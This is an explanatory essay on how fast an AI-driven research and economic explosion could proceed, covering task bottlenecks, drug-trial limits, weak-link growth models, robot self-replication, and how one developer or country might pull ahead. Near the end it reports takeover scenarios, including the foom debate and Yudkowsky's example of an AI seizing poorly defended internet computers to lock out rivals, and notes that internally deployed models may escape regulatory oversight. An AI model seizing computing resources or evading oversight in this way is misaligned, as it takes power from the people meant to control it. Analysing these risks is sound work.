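A deeper problem is the assumption that plenty of work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in hardware research and its output on them grows a million-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, as the simple condition requires, total research effort doubles. If it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, effort can never rise by more than 14%, however fast AI becomes at its 5%. With a weight of 5 on hardware, chips eventually become 32 times better in the first case and about twice as good in the second.

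Davidson and colleagues reply that research effort can keep growing if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. At an elasticity of 0.61, each halving of the human share raises the ceiling about sixfold. This answers the objection in principle, but a fixed 5% would no longer be enough for the model. AI would have to keep mastering new tasks in hardware research, including those that depend on unwritten knowledge and physical experiments.

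Money could remove some bottlenecks more easily than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop that can break because it still needs people, compute or data. Higher output can pay for more compute and data collection, which may restore the loop. Money cannot quickly buy more of a rare human skill, so a task that only a few experts can do may hold up progress longer than a shortage of chips.

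Some people also doubt that software research will be fully automated while AI does only 5% of the work elsewhere. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* sets out the case for this doubt, then responds to it. AI research requires long-term planning, good judgement about which ideas to pursue and skilled use of computers. By the time AI can do all this, the argument goes, it will already have taken over many other remote jobs, and widespread use of AI will be the main source of economic growth. If so, in the model's terms, the economy could approach the 13% threshold across all sectors before any company had fully automated its software research.

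## Why might science, medicine and the wider economy move more slowly?

Much of science and most of the economy depend on processes that faster thinking does not shorten. Cells take time to grow, factories take time to build, and doctors testing a treatment have to wait to see whether patients recover. AI could therefore become as good at biology or engineering as it is at programming and still make slower progress there.

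### What more intelligence cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Economists already think this way about labour and equipment. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Adding brilliant researchers may likewise not help a field that lacks something else it needs.

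Biology is limited mainly by time. Growing bacteria or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, because each builds on the last. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei suspects that a superintelligent physicist would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.

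Other limits come from people. Laws require safety tests, patients have to volunteer for trials, and governments and customers take time to change their minds. An AI system that respected these constraints would have to wait too. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, regulation and setting up supplies of specialised materials all take time.

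Many of these limits loosen over time. Better laboratory models could replace some animal experiments, for example, and governments could simplify clinical trials. Amodei expects AI to be heavily constrained at first and then to find more and more ways around these limits, though never around the laws of physics.

Some delays in science also come from missed ideas rather than slow experiments. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or large budgets.

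Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. The tenfold figure is an informed guess by someone who has worked in biology but also sells AI. Still, his reasoning separates the number of projects that can run at once from the time each one takes, which people often confuse.

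### A faster design stage and an unchanged trial

Drug development shows why the difference matters. Suppose, in round numbers, that finding and designing a drug takes four years, and that testing it in people and getting it approved takes six. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the design stage to about a month, with and without shorter trials.

| | Design | Trials and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
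|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | – |
| Design takes a month | 0.1 years | 6 years | 6.1 years | 1.6 times |
| Trials and approval take nine months | 4 years | 0.75 years | 4.75 years | 2.1 times |
| Both | 0.1 years | 0.75 years | 0.85 years | 12 times |

Design becomes almost 50 times as fast in the second row, but the drug reaches patients only 1.6 times as fast. Even if design were instant, the whole process would be at most 1.67 times as fast. In general, if a share w of the original time stays the same, the whole process can become at most 1/w times as fast.

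The mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months to get approved, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. Most drugs take much longer, partly because of bureaucracy but largely because they barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs only a ninth as many patients. If AI designed much better drugs, trials could become smaller and quicker without any change in the rules.

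This is the most convincing part of Amodei's case, but it applies to some diseases more than others. A trial can quickly show that a vaccine prevents an infection that is spreading widely. A drug that slows ageing could be just as effective, but showing that could take decades unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the outcome.

Trial length also limits how often researchers can learn from their mistakes. If trials run one after another, researchers can complete only one six-year trial in a decade, compared with ten one-year trials, however many drugs AI designs in the meantime. Running more trials in parallel would produce more drugs if there were enough patients and hospitals, but researchers would still have to wait for a trial to finish to learn some of its lessons.

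AI has already made fast progress in a part of biology where these delays hardly apply. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It did this far better than physics-based models developed over decades, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. Laboratories had already measured the shapes of many proteins, so AlphaFold had examples to learn from and its developers could check its predictions straight away. Its output is a computer file that researchers anywhere can use without a factory or a licence, but a drug based on one of those shapes still has to go through trials.

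*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction across science as a whole. It expects the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. It still expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the paper estimates that AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI's effort matched that of humans, the total would start to rise extremely quickly. This is a strong argument that the thinking involved in research would speed up, but a weak one for the rest of laboratory work, because the number of microscopes and trial patients would not also grow 25-fold.

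### When threats move faster than defences

Uneven progress can be dangerous if it helps attackers sooner than defenders. For example, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver a vaccine. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, because a software fix can spread over the same networks as an attack.

Faster vaccine design would give only limited protection against a fast-spreading virus. If 1,000 people have been infected and the total doubles every week, it will reach about 400,000 after two months, the shortest approval time that Amodei considers reasonable. At that rate, the total would exceed the world's population within nine months, so the outbreak would have peaked well before then. Designing the vaccine two weeks faster would cut the number of people infected before the first doses arrived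 by about three quarters. That is a large benefit, but testing and manufacturing take up most of the time, and governments can shorten those stages mainly by preparing for them before an outbreak starts.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. AI brings its full benefits only after it has strengthened nearly every link, but an attacker needs to break just one. A system that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else would do little to increase the supply of houses or hospital beds, yet an attacker could still use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

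Human decision-making is another source of delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the technological change of the past century happens in a tenth of the time. For decision-makers, this would be like keeping the original pace of change but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real one, believed that if the United States had been forced to decide within a day, it would have chosen a much riskier course than it did.

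### Why a very fast sector can add little to total output

The weak-link idea also explains how AI could improve enormously without making the economy grow much faster. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even if the computer can do them almost instantly.

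Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model in which every task is essential. The key number is again σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose the economy has only two tasks, one for AI and one for everybody else, and σ is 0.5. The formula then becomes

output = 1 / (a/X + (1 − a)/Z)

X is the amount of work done on AI's task and Z is the amount done on the other task, each as a multiple of today's amount. The weight a is the share of today's spending that goes to AI's task. The table keeps Z at 1 and increases X.

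| Work done on AI's task (X) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output if a is 2% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.018 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| Total output if a is a third | 1 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

The first row covers software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. The second row covers all work that people could do remotely with a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at roughly a third of GDP. A tenfold increase in this work brings most of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase adds very little.

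The fast sector also shrinks as a share of the economy. When X rises from 1 to 10 in the second row, spending on AI's task falls from a third of the total to under 5%, because the task's price falls faster than its use grows. The economy's growth then depends almost entirely on the other task. Anyone who judged AI only by its share of GDP could conclude it had become less important.

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, which makes the gains even smaller. The next table uses their general formula, in which output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)) when AI's work becomes unlimited.

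| Share of the economy where AI's work becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The result depends heavily on σ. The growth model in which automating 13% of tasks everywhere was enough for an explosion used a σ of 1, at which unlimited work on any one task would make total output unlimited. In a related calculation by Jones, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by just 19%. The formula above gives the same figure when σ is 0.2. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicted that unlimited cognitive labour would raise output about fourfold, so it must assume much easier substitution, a larger share for cognitive work,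 or both.

These calculations also leave out what displaced workers would do next. In the example where AI takes over a third of the economy, workers receive about two-thirds of GDP and half of them lose their old tasks. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, the labour in those jobs would double. With σ at 0.5, output would double instead of rising by half. Many accountants would not become electricians quickly, or at all, but if even some displaced workers change jobs, the weak-link numbers are too low.

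### How quickly could the weak links disappear?

The gain from AI would be limited to a one-off 20% or 50% only if AI stopped taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from machines taking over more tasks, because machines improve faster than people do. If automation in US private business had stopped in 1950, while existing machines kept getting better, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

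Two simulations project this process forward. In the first, machines continue to improve as they have in private business as a whole, where their productivity at a given task has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Economic growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite in the formula shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

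Even in the second simulation, the explosion takes a surprisingly long time. Growth accelerates slowly because the last tasks to be automated limit the whole economy until machines can do them. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate, so the actual economy is not on that path.

Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the measurements behind the model are shaky. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is preliminary, and its forecasts have changed between versions.

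In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links, which economists take more seriously than AI researchers do. In one version of the weak-links model, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. Responding to that version in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to happen sooner and, mainly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30% by then.

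The argument is therefore partly about how fast AI will learn the remaining jobs. The computer industry's past is a poor guide to that because computers only followed instructions. An AI system that could do any remote job would remove many weak links at once, but many of those left would be physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Progress in software is weak evidence of when machines will be able to do either.

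### What AI has done to the economy so far

The largest visible economic effect of AI in 2026 comes from building it rather than using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the US economy would look without the data-centre boom. Construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. The boom also raised share prices, which leads people to spend more and brings the total to about 0.6%. Together, these effects lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

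Those figures measure spending, so they would be the same whether or not the data centres turned out to be useful. Furman sees some signs that AI is also making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

US productivity data also show little sign of an AI boom. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that counts equipment as well as labour and removes the effect of working both harder. By that measure, productivity grew by just 0.07%. Single-year estimates of this kind are noisy, but an effect on the scale of an intelligence explosion would be hard to miss.

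In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. This limited use is one reason the wider economy might move more slowly. The companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but this fast growth is within a small part of the economy. Prices have risen for some data centre supplies, including memory chips, so the AI boom is already running into shortages of physical goods.

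Averages also hide large differences between companies. In an interview with 冯 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman says some firms have become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, with little result so far. Most firms have not adopted it on any real scale. Perhaps 10% have found out how to use it well and gained a lot. If all firms were the same size, and those 10% became 20% more productive while another 10% became 5% less productive, national productivity would rise by only 1.5%.

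Furman expects the slower firms to catch up, and thinks productivity would keep rising even if AI models stopped improving, because companies use only a small fraction of what the models can do. Furman forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point a year would be an excellent result for an ordinary technology, but the economy would still be moving much more slowly than AI research.

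The effects also differ by occupation. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that AI may be replacing some programming work but that hospitals want more radiologists than before. AI can read scans, which lets each radiologist handle many more of them, but someone still has to do the rest of the job.

### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how quickly AI improves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but they dispute the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle between an invention and its use.

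Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others object that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this objection but add that people can change how trials work. For instance, regulators could accept more evidence from computer simulations. On this view, the speed of medical progress is partly a political choice, and a country that reformed its trials could benefit from the same AI years before one that did not.

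Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view they reject. They disagree with him less than this suggests, because Amodei also expects trials, regulation and habits to slow progress. But he expects AI to help people get around these obstacles within 5 to 10 years. Kapoor and colleagues expect changing institutions to remain slow and difficult, and want people to start now.

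Past adoption supports those who expect slower change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds that where mistakes can kill people, the use of AI has lagged decades behind its invention. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that failed in hospitals. But caution is not always justified. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even where these are safer than human drivers.

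Slow adoption of AI by existing organisations may not slow the wider economy. If AI systems could run a whole company, someone could start one without old computer systems, long-serving managers or staff to retrain. It could win customers from established firms, which would then have to adapt or close.

How fast an AI-run company could grow depends on what it needs besides intelligence. A company that sells software or advertising needs little more than computers and customers, so an AI-run rival could grow in weeks. A hospital needs a building, licences, insurance and patients who trust it, and a power company needs land and a connection to the grid. Regulators can also require a person to remain responsible for a decision, whoever owns the firm. At first, AI-run companies would probably transform lightly regulated digital industries, while hospitals and power grids changed at close to their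 old speed.

### Robots that build robots

Physical industry might eventually speed up. If robots could mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots and factories, industry could grow without more workers. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

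The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A steel mill needs ore, electricity and machines, and the makers of those machines need steel. Binder uses the tables to work out how fast the whole set of industries could reproduce itself if labour were free.

A much simpler calculation shows roughly what this requires. Jones and Tonetti's model has about $2.50 of buildings and equipment for every dollar of yearly output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. If machines did all the work and output rose in proportion to capital, yearly growth would equal the share of output reinvested, divided by 2.5, minus 5%.

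| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the model's usual rate) | 3% | 23 years |
| 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 100% | 35% | 2.3 years |

Full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. People would also have to invest most of their output in making more machines. Each dollar of capital now produces 40 cents of output a year. For the economy to double in a year, each dollar would have to produce about $1.05 of new capital. A self-reproducing set of industries could plausibly do much better than 40 cents, because it would not need to build houses and its factories could run all night without overtime pay. Even so, annual doubling seems to require an economy organised around growth.

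Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, says the estimate holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder does not think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier, and expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable buildings and equipment that pay for themselves quickly. The laws of thermodynamics would eventually limit how fast physical industry could grow.

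The weakest assumption behind an industrial explosion is that machines can do everything. No existing factory can build a copy of itself without people, and Forethought itself notes that robots have improved relatively slowly. Current AI models still misjudge positions and directions in pictures, which would be a serious handicap on a building site. If people still had to do 5% of the work and the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 0.3, output could never rise more than 3.6-fold, which is fewer than two doublings. An industrial explosion would therefore require robots that could do even the awkward jobs, such as repairing each other in places nobody had planned for.

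The change could begin before robots are that good. AI systems could direct human workers through a phone or headset, so that a newcomer could do a skilled repair. The AI systems could also use robots for the tasks robots did reliably. Factories would then make more robots, which would gather the experience robots currently lack. Output could grow unusually fast in this period, but the number of available workers would still limit it.

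Binder also argues that competition would make it hard for any country to choose slow growth. A country could decide to protect its landscape or keep robots out of most jobs, but a rival without such limits would soon be able to produce far more of everything, including weapons.

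## Could one company or country pull far ahead of the rest?

A country that keeps robots out of most jobs would fall behind by choice. A company or country could also fall behind because a rival's AI research started accelerating first. The size of the gap would depend largely on how easily improvements spread between developers, which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating in 2008.

### One project or the whole economy?

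*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two disagreed about whether one AI could pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that within weeks it went from too weak to notice to strong enough to take over the world. They called this "foom". Hanson expected the gains to spread through many firms that would trade tools and knowledge and grow together.

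Yudkowsky's position assumes that improvements mostly stay where they are made. In 2008, AI programs differed so much in design that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another. He expected this to continue, and thought even two copies of the same program would form their own concepts and in effect think in different languages. An AI could therefore improve its own code far more easily than sell the improvement to a system with a different design, and the gains would compound inside one project.

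Yudkowsky also assumed that ideas matter more than hardware. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks both men's predictions, he guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer. If so, a small team would not need a data centre, and its rivals might have no warning.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In one 1968 demonstration, the team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large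 community of makers and users.

For AI, Hanson thought the answer depends on whether architecture (a system's basic design) or content (what it has learned) matters more. One team could race ahead if it found a few brilliant changes in architecture and those mattered most. But if content matters most and systems share standards, everyone draws on the same growing stock of content. Even twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would improve it only about a million-fold, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

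Hanson thought that within a century the world economy might shift, over several years, to growing 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The dispute was about whether one project would make that shift alone.

### What later events say about the dispute

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. AI designs have become much more alike, and most now use the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another, and can average the parameters of two related image generators to get a working mixture.

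Hardware also mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded mainly because its creators ran a large network on graphics chips. Between then and 2020, the compute used for training runs doubled every six months.

Yudkowsky was right about other things. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts into a database by hand, but modern AI systems don't need it. He also thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to come first than AI written by people. In *Foom Update*, a 2022 post, Hanson observed that new systems were getting impressive results from fairly simple designs and enormous datasets, but he still thought far too many people treated foom as the default.

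This record comes from years when people did the research, and their ideas spread as they published papers, shared code and changed jobs. Automated researchers do not leave for a competitor, and a company can keep their discoveries on its own servers. The need for huge data centres makes a takeover by a small project unlikely, but it also limits the race to companies that can afford them. Events have therefore counted against Yudkowsky's scenario of a small, unnoticed project, but they do not rule out a company with more chips than its rivals pulling far ahead.

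### How acceleration stretches a lead

Suppose a rival is always four months behind the leader. If the leader's pace of progress rises tenfold and stays there, the same four-month lead will amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace.

The gap between a leader and its rivals takes time to grow. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress rises gradually to ten times its starting level. A rival following the same path four months later would be about 7 months of progress behind when the leader's pace had doubled, and about 22 months behind when it reached tenfold. The gap would grow to 40 months only if the leader kept up the tenfold pace for another four months.

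Shorter generation times also widen the leader's advantage. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, a rival four months behind uses the same generation as the leader a third of the time. If one arrives every month, that rival is always four generations behind. If each generation is 50% better than the last, the leader's AI is then about five times as good as the rival's. This is one reason Ord expects automated research to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

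In practice, a rival might do better or worse than it would by following the same path. The table starts with a four-month gap and assumes the leader's pace suddenly rises to ten times today's. It shows the gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| What the rival does | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up tenfold, four months after the leader | 40 | 40 |
| Never speeds up | 40 | 112 |
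| Uses the leader's public models to reach half the leader's pace after four months | 40 | 80 |
| Copies the leader's ideas, cutting its delay to two months | 20 | 20 |
| Obtains more compute and reaches 1.5 times the leader's pace after four months | 40 | 0 |

A rival that uses the leader's public models still falls further behind, but more slowly. Copying the leader's ideas stops the gap from growing but doesn't let the rival overtake. More compute could put the rival ahead, though in this example it would have to move 1.5 times as fast as the leader for eight months just to catch up.

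An advantage in compute can also grow. In the research equation, this happens if r is above 1 and doubling the number of automated researchers doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1). The next table compares two companies that start with equally good software but different amounts of compute, with the leader's starting pace set to 1.

| Rival's compute, compared with the leader's | Rival's pace at the start | Rival's pace when the leader reaches 10, with nothing shared | The same, if the rival can copy all the leader's software at once |
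|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 |

A rival company with half the leader's chips starts out at half the leader's pace but ends up 11 times slower, because the leader's software improves sooner and each improvement speeds up the next. If the rival can copy that software, it stays at half the leader's pace. Hanson and Yudkowsky were in effect arguing about which of the table's last two columns is closer to the truth.

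If r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks instead. By the time the leader's pace has halved, a rival with half the compute is working two-thirds as fast as the leader. A runaway lead therefore requires both accelerating progress and improvements that are hard to copy.

### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer the best public evidence of how quickly new abilities spread. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so there is little sign of a change.

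The lag between closed models and comparable open ones has varied. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. These scores are uncertain, and the interval around Kimi K2.6's score (148.4 to 159.3) is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

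Even so, an 8-point lead could matter a great deal for automated research. If *TasteVal* is right that the value of a model's research taste doubles every 4.6 points, that lead is worth as much as having about 3.3 times the compute for experiments.

Measuring the lag in months can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, so it doesn't predict how long open models will take to reach today's frontier.

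How far open models lag behind the frontier also depends on the skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they are about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. A country that relied on open models could therefore be close to the frontier in programming but further behind in work that depends on vision.

The leading closed developers were closer to one another. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ranged from 155.1 to 159.4. If 8 points correspond to four months, OpenAI was about two months ahead of Meta. That lead is small today, but it could grow to 20 months of progress at today's pace if OpenAI's pace rose tenfold and Meta's did the same two months later.

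### Chips and learning from a rival's answers

Compute is distributed much less evenly than ideas. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI chips and is more than a year old, but missing data alone can't explain a fivefold difference.

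Followers have so far needed much less compute than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one-eleventh of its speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored within 2 points of GPT-5. If training efficiency improves about threefold a year, six months of progress explains less than a twofold reduction in compute. The rest of the difference may reflect errors in the estimates, different design choices or learning from competitors.

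A developer can learn from a competitor through distillation. It asks the competitor's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model can pick up useful ways of solving problems that the leader used a lot of compute to discover. However, distillation works best for catching up. It requires access to the stronger model, and it gives the follower little help with problems that model cannot solve.

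US policy is making both ways of catching up harder. Chinese developers have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources saying Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

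Less frequent releases would increase a developer's average lag even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose a developer is 4 months behind the frontier on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag varies between 4 and 10 months and averages 7. If it releases one every year, its lag varies between 4 and 16 months and averages 10. Other Chinese developers may release models in between, so China's average lag would grow less than Moonshot's.

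The export rule would probably matter more in a software explosion than in a slower one that included chip production. If software improved enormously within a year, Chinese companies would have to rely on the chips they could already use. Over a decade, the rule would give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

### Models that outsiders never see

Comparisons of public models leave out the newer ones that developers are already using internally. If the leading company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival four months behind its public model is seven months behind its internal one. If progress were ten times faster than today, that seven-month gap could equal 70 months of progress at today's pace.

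The gap between public and internal models may already be large. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest of these can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

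A company that withholds a model could protect the public from misuse, but it could also increase its lead. Competitors could not build on the model or distil it, while the company's researchers could keep using it to develop the next one. The company could also still lose control of the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

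The need for revenue may limit how long a company can keep its best models to itself. Developers need customers to help pay for chips, and a company that sold only old models would lose business to competitors with better ones. That pressure would weaken if investors or a government were willing to fund the company without sales, or if older models remained good enough for most customers.

Regulation also tends to focus on models that customers can use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, find that ambiguities in US and EU rules could let internal systems escape the oversight that lawmakers intended. They also point out that a company can keep changing an internal system after an assessment, so the assessment may soon be out of date. A government might therefore learn of a large lead only after a company already has it.

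### Which countries would each kind of explosion favour?

Which country is most likely to lead depends on whether AI progress accelerates through software alone, through software and chip technology, or through the whole industrial base. Forethought compares these three scenarios.

| Type of explosion | Who would control it | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
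| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with influence from the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
| Full-stack | Those groups, plus mining, construction and energy companies | The countries above, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

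A software explosion would favour the United States because most AI compute and leading developers are there. Other countries would have little time to build their own data centres and chip factories. A large enough explosion could concentrate power in a single company.

Once progress depended on better chips, the United States would need its allies. The most advanced chip factories, for example, need machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Suppliers would share in the profits and could threaten to withhold parts. This is one reason Hanson expects smaller differences between competitors when they need things from each other.

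A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can build quickly. Forethought thinks China and Saudi Arabia could do well because they combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation, and that authoritarian countries might have an advantage over democracies. But a country would also need access to good AI. If the United States had already gone through a large software explosion, it could begin the industrial phase with better robot designs and factory plans than anyone else.

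A pause between phases of the intelligence explosion would help countries that are behind. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousand-fold and then slows. Chinese developers could copy the software during the slowdown, and China could then use its manufacturing strength to expand faster. If software improved a million-fold and chip technology took over immediately, there would be no such pause.

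Governments can influence whether one company or country pulls far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between those countries. This policy would have to start early, because governments cannot move chip factories during a software explosion.

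### Would a lead last long enough to matter?

A lead equal to 40 months of progress could disappear quickly, because software improvements on a fixed stock of chips must eventually slow down, and a rival with similar chips could reach the same point four months after the leader. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those four months to gain something its rivals could not win back.

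Hanson noted that the first competitor gains a further advantage if a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then keeps other AIs out. The captured computing power would speed up the leader's research and could slow everyone else's.

A company or country with a four-month lead could carry out a cyberattack in that time much more easily than it could build a new army or chip factory. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who feared this might act first. Even a short lead could therefore be dangerous, because nobody would know in advance how long it would last.

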